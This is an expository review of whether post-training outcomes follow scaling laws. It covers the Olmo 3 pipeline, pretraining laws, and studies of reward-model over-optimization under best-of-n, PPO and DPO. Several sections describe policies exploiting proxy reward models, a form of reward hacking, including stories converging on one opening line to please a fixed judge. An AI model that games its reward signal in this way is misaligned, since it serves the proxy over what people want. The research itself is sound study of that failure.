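# Whether post-training outcomes follow scaling laws at all

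## What a scaling law claims, and why post-training might not have one

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the outcome of a training run from quantities such as model size, the amount of data or compute (the number of arithmetic operations the training takes). Its users expect it to hold beyond the range of the runs they fitted it on. The best-known examples describe pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. Developers use these formulas to plan runs that are too expensive to repeat. Post-training is all the training after that phase, and it turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions and works through problems. Researchers disagree about whether post-training has scaling laws too, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because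 they use the same phrase for different claims.

### One model, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so others can follow a single model through its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The largest reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

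Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. Two shorter stages followed, one with 100 billion tokens weighted toward math, code and question answering, and another with 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. Post-training starts from the resulting model, called the base model.

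The first post-training stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. The team used about 2.25 million examples, with answers and explicit reasoning written by other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. It discarded answers that were incomplete or failed its checks. The team tried four learning rates, which control how much each step adjusts the parameters, and merged two of the resulting models.

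Next came training on preferences, which has two main methods. In the older one, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Reinforcement learning (RL) then adjusts the language model toward answers that score well. The other method, preference optimization, uses no separate reward model. Its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that DPO needs no new answers from the model during training. The Olmo team used DPO with 200,000 pairs, taking the preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. Oddly, training Olmo to imitate the larger model's answers directly made it worse at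 this point, while contrasting them with bad answers made it better.

The last stage was RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Olmo's version had roughly 100,000 prompts in math, coding, instruction following and chat, with a language model as judge where no program could decide. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and the update makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. If every answer in a group gets the same score there is nothing to learn from it, and the team drops the group. The first release stopped after 750 steps. The team then let the run go on to 2,300 steps, which took another 21 days on 224 processors, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour; the main pretraining run took roughly 980,000.)

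The usual measure of how far such training has moved a model from its starting point is the KL divergence. To compute it, researchers sample answers from the trained model, take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, and average the results. The divergence is zero before training and grows as the two distributions separate. Some methods penalize it, and some studies use it instead of compute to measure how much optimization has taken place.

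Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion model after each stage. A selection of their scores:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
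| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

The two math rows report ordinary accuracy, also known as pass@1. Many RL studies also report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, its pass@1 will rise, but its pass@k for large k will barely increase.

A law for "the outcome" of this process has to specify which score in the table it predicts, because the scores don't move together. AIME rises at every stage, while the chat score gains nine and a half points from DPO and loses all of them during RL.

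### The law that pretraining has

Pretraining offers a much simpler target. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modeled the final loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to finished runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) quotes the estimates A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. With these exponents, doubling the parameters removes about 21 percent of A/N^α, and doubling the tokens removes about 18 percent of B/D^β. Both terms are power laws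 because these proportions stay the same however large the model or dataset already is.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens to get the lowest loss. Training takes about 6ND operations, so fixing the compute fixes the product of N and D. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* explains that running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter per token, and computing the adjustments takes twice as many. From more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a large model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens,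 and it outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tests.

Scaling laws were easier to find in pretraining because everyone was minimizing the same loss and the recipe (every choice in a run other than its scale) had largely settled. The loss also has little noise, since it yields a measurement at every token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports some trends that span more than seven orders of magnitude.

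Extrapolation means using a fitted formula outside the range of its data, and its distance is usually given as a ratio of compute. The most impressive published example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would pass a set of programming tests, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. Those predictions were good except on the easiest problems, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. To make them, OpenAI had to use the average logarithm of the pass rate, and it left out the 15 hardest problems. Even in this example, predicting a test score took more careful handling than predicting the loss.

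### Reasons to doubt a counterpart

Post-training has more inputs than N and D. The result may depend on the size of the base model, the number and length of the examples, and, in RL, the number of prompts, answers per prompt and steps. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) argue for this reason that post-training has no single law like those for pretraining, though they do find regular trends along separate axes. The objection is weak on its own, because a formula can have more terms, although fitting them would take more runs.

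Differences in the starting point are a deeper problem. A pretraining run begins from random parameters, so two runs with the same N, D and data begin more or less alike. A post-training run begins from a base model, and base models with the same N can differ in how much code and math they were trained on and whether the last stretch of their pretraining included worked reasoning. The Olmo team reran its post-training stages with different settings to find what suited a given base model, explaining that the theory of post-training, and of RL in particular, is "less developed".

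Doubling the data is also less well defined in post-training than in pretraining, where it mostly means drawing more text of roughly the same kind. Post-training datasets are small and hand-assembled, and a third of Olmo's SFT examples come from one collection of math problems. Doubling such a set could mean adding more of that collection, more answers to the same prompts, or a new source, and there's no reason to expect the same effect from each. In RL, the data also changes during training, because the model generates it and prompts that the model always solves drop out. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues suspect for this reason that RL obeys different laws from supervised learning. Their paper, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), covers game-playing agents rather than language models. Their own fitted laws predicted well, but they argue against expecting such laws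 in every RL environment.

RL also optimizes only a stand-in for what people want. Researchers distinguish the proxy reward, the score that training pushes up, from the gold reward, the score that an experiment treats as the true one. Past some point, raising the proxy reward can lower the gold reward, which is called over-optimization. Even a perfect forecast of the proxy reward would not predict this drop.

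Lastly, most of the scores have a maximum. Olmo's MATH score could move by only 0.6 points after SFT because so little room was left. A log-linear law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, must fail before the score reaches 100 percent. A sigmoid law, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute that flattens toward a fixed ceiling, avoids this problem, but the ceiling is hard to estimate before the curve begins to flatten. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that the curve typically flattens so late that most runs with limited compute never reach that point. Over the part of the run that people can afford, both formulas may fit equally well yet predict quite different scores at higher compute.

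Two newsletter writers take a middle position. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* argues that RL curves are useful for choosing which design to train in a long run, but probably don't reveal anything as fundamental as the pretraining law does. Wolfe finds them informative, but messier and more specific to each setup than pretraining laws.

### Reasons to expect one anyway

Researchers have already published post-training curves that predicted results they did not yet have. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) predicted the later part of long RL runs, and they believe RL can be nearly as predictable as pretraining if the recipe is stable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) goes further and proposes a law, based on the amount of preference data and the allowed KL divergence, that holds across model sizes and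 optimization methods. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also suggests that post-training is regular, and uses pretraining loss to predict what RL will achieve.

Skeptics can also hold post-training to a standard that pretraining doesn't meet. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers usually study pretraining laws with the architecture and training data held constant. A different training recipe may give a different result. For example, given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have made each about 3.2 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how the learning rate falls during training. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no consensus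 on how far one can safely extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

A post-training formula that holds only for one base model, one data mixture and one recipe can still be a scaling law, but a less useful one. Pretraining teams use similar enough methods that a law fitted on one project has a fair chance of holding on the next. Khatri and colleagues write that RL has no such standard recipe yet. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a study of training one model to match another, adds that post-training papers predict different quantities from different inputs, and warns against applying a formula from one setting to another.

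### Four claims that can come apart

Most arguments about post-training scaling laws concern one of four claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the rest.

A within-run forecast predicts the later part of a training run from its earlier part. For example, someone fits a curve to the first quarter of an RL run, writes down where the run will end, and lets it continue. The method works if its forecasts land within the stated error on runs that nobody picked for their smoothness. A run that follows its curve early and then stalls or collapses counts against it. Success within runs doesn't show that one model's results predict another's. Runs at 8 and 32 billion parameters might each be easy to forecast even if no formula connects their ceilings (the performance a fitted curve gives for unlimited compute). Forecasting from the first quarter also extrapolates by only a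 factor of four, compared with ten thousand for GPT-4's loss.

A cross-size law predicts the result for a model that hasn't yet been through post-training. For example, researchers might fit a formula to models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters after the same post-training, then use it to forecast the result for 32 billion. The analogous claim for data extrapolates from small datasets to a larger one. Only the held-out model tests the law, because a formula with three free constants can pass through almost any three points. The law fails if the large model's result differs from the forecast by more than repeated runs of that model differ from each other. Because the law uses only final results, it could hold even where individual training curves are too jagged to forecast. It could also hold within one model family while a different family of the same sizes gets different results.

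The link from pretraining to outcome predicts post-training results from a measurement of the base model, usually its loss, instead of from its size. Suppose a small model trained on many tokens and a large one trained on few reach the same pretraining loss. If such pairs consistently perform equally well after identical post-training, the link is real. Two base models with equal loss that perform very differently afterward, perhaps because one was trained on more mathematics, would refute it. The link can hold where a cross-size law fails, because when models in a family were trained on unequal amounts of data, size alone may mislead while loss still predicts the outcome. The link does not establish what path a run takes or which recipe is best.

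Rank transfer is how well the order of recipes at small scale holds at large scale. It doesn't depend on a formula, since one recipe could beat another at every size even if neither's score was predictable. Testing it requires running the same recipes at both scales and counting how many pairs keep their order, with enough repeats to tell a reversal from noise. Rank transfer can fail even when every recipe follows a scaling law exactly. Suppose recipe A scores 50 at a small amount of compute and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, while recipe B scores 45 and gains 8. A leads until compute reaches about 18 times the starting amount, and at 100 times B leads 61 to 58. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports reversals of this sort between model sizes.

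Developers still rely on rank transfer. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the 32-billion model. On the 2024 AIME problems, the 7-billion model scored higher after DPO (74.6) than after the RL that followed (71.6), while the 32-billion model scored slightly higher after RL (76.8) than after DPO (76.0). This is only weak evidence that rankings can change with scale, because a gap of 0.8 is little more than the noise in that test.

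## Experiments that replace human judgment with a fixed model

Fitting a curve to post-training requires quality scores at many points of many runs. People are slow and expensive judges, and they disagree enough that each point would need many votes. Some researchers therefore use a large reward model instead. Its score for an answer is the true score by definition, and computing it takes one run of the model. These experiments have produced some of the tidiest formulas in post-training, though the formulas may be tidy partly because a model replaced the human judges.

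### The gold and proxy design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design at OpenAI. It works as follows:

1. Take a large reward model, the gold model, to supply the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project.
2. Sample two answers to each prompt from a language model and label the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They labeled 100,000 pairs this way and kept a tenth of them for validation.
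3. Train smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. Theirs ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimize a language model, called the policy in this literature, against one of the proxies, and track the gold score of its answers along the way.

The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and had already been through SFT. Gao and colleagues optimized it both by RL with PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the standard algorithm, and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n involves no training; the policy writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

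One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge answer, but its gold score was −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes and scored well on both measures. Scores on single prompts jump around like this, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

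### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. They fitted one formula for each way of optimizing:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constant α mostly sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain.

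For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the formula gives a peak height of α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

For RL, the slope is α − β − β log d. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its value there is β times that distance. It then declines more slowly than for best-of-n, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

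The location of the RL peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small errors in the constants move it a long way. If α/β is 3, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 55. If it is 3.3, the peak is at about 99. The curve is flat near the top, though, so someone who used 3.3 when the true ratio was 3 would stop far too late but lose less than 6 percent of the available gain. The formula could therefore be useful for choosing a stopping point even if it locates the peak badly.

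Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula still held. This was a true advance prediction, although the extrapolation looks smaller when measured in d, the formula's variable, which rose from 2.4 to 3.2. For RL, they fitted the early part of the curves and compared the fit with the rest, but they had chosen the formula after seeing whole curves. The RL formula also can't be right at the very start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version extrapolated worse.

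Strangely, they never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, the quantity that the optimization directly raises.

### Why the gold score falls, and whether it must

A proxy can be wrong without producing the rise and fall that recurs in these plots. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount. It still ranks all the answers correctly, so choosing by it does no harm.

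Random errors in the proxy aren't enough to explain why the gold score falls either. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, then a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Some of the optimization only selects for favorable noise, but the gold score keeps rising. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, and the proxy might keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

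In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tried to determine which shapes the true-reward curve can take under best-of-n and similar methods. They list four: a steady gain, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and an immediate decline. Their theorem states that the curve can change direction at most once, whatever the true reward is.

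The gold quality of best-of-n answers can rise and fall more than once as n grows. If the only good answers lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and between the 99.9th and 99.99th, best-of-3 returns a good answer about 61 percent of the time, best-of-50 about 5 percent, and best-of-1,000 about 54 percent, before the rate falls again. Best-of-n does produce a single hump if average gold quality rises and falls only once as the proxy score increases. The single hump in the data of Gao and colleagues therefore depends partly on how their proxies' errors were distributed across proxy scores, and other proxies' errors could be distributed differently.

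### What moved the coefficients

Curves for one proxy are of limited use unless α and β follow a pattern across proxies. With the policy and the amount of training data held constant, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. For RL, the same α fit every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. The formula for the RL peak therefore implies that a larger proxy allows more optimization before the score declines, and a higher peak score.

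This is the closest the paper comes to a law across model sizes, but the size that varies is the reward model's. Gao and colleagues excluded two even smaller proxy reward models, which performed barely better than chance and fell off the trend. They tested extrapolation to higher KL, meaning more optimization, but not to larger proxies.

More training data for the proxy also helped, but the coefficients' dependence on it was, in the paper's words, "not as cleanly described". Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size hardly improved on guessing. Training on the same data four times did not change the gold score, but using four times as many distinct comparisons made a large difference. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass the threshold. This contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, so it may be specific to this setup.

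The experiments used only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This is weak evidence for leaving policy size out of the formula. It also shows that the size of the gain depends on the starting policy, even if the KL divergence at which the score peaks doesn't.

RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a comparable gold score, because RL can change the policy in ways that don't affect reward. KL divergence is therefore a flawed measure of optimization, and a KL budget chosen for one method is a poor guide to another. Penalizing KL divergence during RL didn't help in these experiments. It stopped the policy from moving further, which had the same effect on the gold score as ending the run early.

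### Preference optimization has a hump too

DPO and similar methods have no separate proxy reward model to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that they would over-optimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these methods on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs.

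All three methods use the margin by which training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. DPO always rewards a larger margin, but each further increase earns less. SLiC gives no further reward once the margin reaches a threshold. IPO targets a fixed margin and penalizes exceeding it. Each method has a coefficient that controls how far the policy may drift, and Rafailov and colleagues tried seven values for every method and model size.

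Their measurement differs from the original design because people provided the training labels, while GPT-4 judged each summary against a human-written one. A falling win rate could therefore reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the human labelers as well as over-optimization in the original sense.

The win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The RL formula of Gao and colleagues had half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the same shape as their best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the RL formula. These last two formulas give different rates of decline after the peak, and neither can hold indefinitely, because a win rate can't go below zero.

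Over-optimization depended on both the training method and the model's size. With the same coefficients, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from its starting point than the larger models and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less, and hardly at all with IPO. Many of its runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. For DPO and SLiC, the trained model's accuracy at separating preferred from rejected answers was nearly unrelated to its win rate.

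Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the DPO loss not fully determining the policy. The loss depends only on differences between answers in the dataset, so a model can minimize it while moving probability to answers that nobody compared. Their smallest example has three possible answers and two labels, which disagree about which of the first two is better. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two minimizes the loss, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which isn't in the data.

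They ran each configuration once, reported no error bars and lacked the resources to test larger models. They found the hump again in a second model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on a different preference dataset. But with three sizes and one run of each, their results are much better evidence that the shape recurs than that a formula can predict the outcome at the next size.

### How much a preference dataset can buy

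*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, starts from theory to study how the attainable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. Gao and colleagues couldn't describe this relationship cleanly.

Imagine a large pool of possible answers, each with a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p. The dataset contains M comparisons between answers in the pool. A policy must pick an admissible answer using only those comparisons, and its KL divergence from a base policy that knows nothing about the scores may not exceed K. The theorem states that its expected gain over the base policy is at most

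σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first of the proof's two bounds on the gain uses only K. The scores of the base policy's choices are normally distributed around their average, and a standard inequality limits how far a second distribution can shift that average, given its KL divergence from the first. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Minimizing this over t gives a bound of σ√(2K).

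The second bound uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so on average the policy gains nothing by choosing one. At best it picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws. By the same calculation as before, its expected gain is then at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Since both bounds apply, the smaller one is the limit.

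This limit holds however the data is used. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come close to it by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers. When K and the effective amount of data are both large, the gain from this construction is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound, and the gain has the same form with noisy labels. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow like log(pM), because a larger budget can't extract any more from the data.

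The theorem describes the height of the peak but doesn't explain the decline after it. In the construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each gold score given the data. Optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the expected gold score, so over-optimization requires a proxy with systematic errors.

The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Ignoring p, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by 40 percent, from about 2.53 to 3.55. Another factor of 500, to 150 million comparisons, would add only 22 percent. The 40 percent isn't a forecast of the gain, because the bound also depends on p. If p were 0.01, the upper bound would rise by 84 percent over the same range.

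### The test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model from Nvidia as the gold model. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers, or 300 pairs, for each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

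They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, applied best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold gain for each proxy. A second method, tilting, reweights the same answers by proxy score and approximates what ideal RL with a KL penalty would produce. For each setting they fitted a straight line, a + b·f(M), to ten proxies, trying four choices of f. Some of the resulting R² values, the share of variation that the line accounts for:

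| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels, a fit to √(log M) had an R² of 97 to 99 percent at all three sizes, which is the range given in the paper's abstract. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, the R² was about 95 to 96 percent. The experiment rules out growth in proportion to M or √M and supplies the pattern for data size that was missing in 2022.

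The case for √(log M) over plain log M is weaker. Significance tests favor √(log M) for the 1.7- and 4-billion proxies with exact labels, but they can't distinguish the two formulas at 0.6 billion, where log M fits slightly better once the labels are noisy. The choice matters for planning because the formulas give different forecasts for larger datasets. If both agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M predicts the same gain from the next 500-fold increase, while √(log M) predicts 77 percent of that gain. The R² values don't show which forecast is more reliable, because they measure only how well each line fits the ten points used to produce it.

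The theorem also matches the experiment less closely than the fits suggest. In the theorem, comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset, but every answer in the evaluation was outside it, so the theorem's model, taken literally, would allow no gain. Real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones, and p has to account for all of that generalization.

The theorem is a good reason to try √(log M), but the fit has to be judged on the data. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8. If p were close to 1, the KL limit would become the smaller of the two limits after roughly 1,500 comparisons, and the upper bound would be flat for most of the experiment. The measured gains kept rising, so either p is below about 0.005 or the proxies extract much less from each comparison than the bound permits. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed, at least for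 the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

They also increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, so the law describes the combined effect of more comparisons and more varied prompts. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons on the same few prompts might improve results much less. Both methods only select among or reweight existing answers, so the experiments didn't train a policy. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

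### Changing the judge, the proxy and the policy

Together, these studies varied the size of the proxy, the noise in the labels and the optimizer, and the broad pattern held. All three are easy to change within the design, but changing the judge is harder, and the evidence there is less reassuring.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports the most direct test. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on preferences from three sources: crowdworkers, a pool of 13 differently prompted simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped, and a single GPT-4 prompt. The GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but it was more consistent, differing from its own majority choice 10 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people. Over-optimization appeared with the crowdworkers and the varied pool but not with the single GPT-4 prompt, where optimization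 seemed safe for much longer than it was with people.

Gao and colleagues saw over-optimization with consistent labels, so it doesn't require label noise. Their proxies were all smaller than the gold model, some two thousand times smaller, and they sampled up to 60,000 answers, while AlpacaFarm stopped at 1,024. That probably gave them enough errors to exploit without any noise. Still, the comparison suggests that quality can peak later with a consistent judge than with people. A developer who copied a stopping point from such an experiment could optimize past the peak.

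The design does better at ranking methods. With the varied pool of simulated annotators, AlpacaFarm's ranking of methods had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback. GPT-4 alone put best-of-1,024 well ahead of PPO, whereas people preferred PPO.

The way a proxy is used can also change the curve. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the rise and fall with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same curve under PPO with another model family. Coste and colleagues then trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds and gave each answer the lowest of the five scores. This eliminated the decline under best-of-n, at least up to 12,500 samples, but under PPO it also took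 a small KL penalty. β therefore depends on how the proxy is used as well as on its size, and a better method can push the peak outside the measured range.

In the newest study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained actual policies. They used a 32-billion-parameter gold model for creative writing, which they had trained on Reddit votes. Their proxies, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were language models that gave verdicts in words, either immediately or after reasoning. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on fresh pairs of the policies' own stories, using the proxy to choose the winner of each pair.

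The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often than the immediate-answer proxies did at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with the immediate-answer proxies reached a higher gold rating. Even within one reasoning proxy's training run, a version with 79 percent accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82 percent. These results suggest that a proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how good the resulting policy will be. The two kinds of proxy also had different training methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the worse results.

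Raychev and colleagues found a regular trend with size. A formula using the logarithms of policy and proxy size accounted for 95 percent of the variation in gold ratings. But they fitted six constants to 16 configurations, and they don't present the formula as a universal law.

These studies leave the effect of policy size unsettled. Two policy sizes peaked together in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, while smaller models over-optimized sooner in those of Rafailov and colleagues. With the reasoning proxies of Raychev and colleagues, the largest policy declined first: the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130, the 4-billion one near step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run. Some of the conflict may be only apparent, because in DPO on fixed data the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy also means a better proxy. In addition, a policy that peaks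 at an earlier step does not necessarily peak at a smaller KL divergence. A formula for the gold score would still need a term for the policy, and nobody yet knows its form.

A policy can also learn preferences peculiar to a fixed judge. Raychev and colleagues found that 94 percent of the stories behind one of the high gold ratings began with the same line. They then had a different, larger model compare stories from the two kinds of proxy, and it chose those from the immediate-answer proxies in 42 of 80 cases, which is no clear preference. Part of the advantage in gold rating may therefore be specific to that gold model.

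The starting policy and the prompts need the same scrutiny. Gao and colleagues took their prompts from the InstructGPT collection, though they mention visually similar results in a question-answering setup. Aouad and colleagues used one model to write every answer for both training and evaluation. A different starting policy would give the proxy different answers to learn from and change the point from which d is measured. None of these studies used constants fitted with one gold model or starting policy to forecast the result for another.

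## Fits across model size and amount of data

Researchers have looked for scaling laws that hold across model sizes in reward models, SFT and RL by training models of several sizes, often on several amounts of data, and fitting one formula to all the results. Most of these experiments show smooth trends, but they differ in how far researchers extrapolated the trend and in how many conditions had to stay fixed for it to appear.

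### Reward models trained on human votes

Unlike the gold-model experiments, in which a model supplied the preferences, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used human preferences. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, collected about 15 million pairs of answers to the same question from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, the answer with more net votes counts as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on a single pass through the pairs, with the same learning rate and batch size for all three. A reward model scores each answer, and the difference between the two scores determines the probability it gives to the preferred answer. Its loss on the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability.

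They tracked this loss on 12 test sets. Adversarial tests pair a sound answer with a polished one that contains a planted error or misses the question. Objective tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, in subjects such as math and code. Subjective tests record which answer people, or in one case GPT-4, liked better. The test loss changed as follows as the training data grew:

| Test sets | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
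|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3) | falls | falls | falls |
| Objective (6) | improves on none | falls weakly on two, rises on some harder ones | falls on all six |
| Subjective (3) | no fall | no fall | no fall |

Wang and colleagues describe the falling losses as power laws, but they give no exponents and did not predict any model's loss from smaller models. Results on the objective tests suggest that such predictions would have been hard. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, loss rose with more data for the 7-billion-parameter model but fell for the 72-billion-parameter model. In the largest run, the training loss suddenly dropped after about 12.6 million pairs while the gradients spiked, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the model finding a better representation of preferences. A smooth curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs would not have predicted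 this drop.

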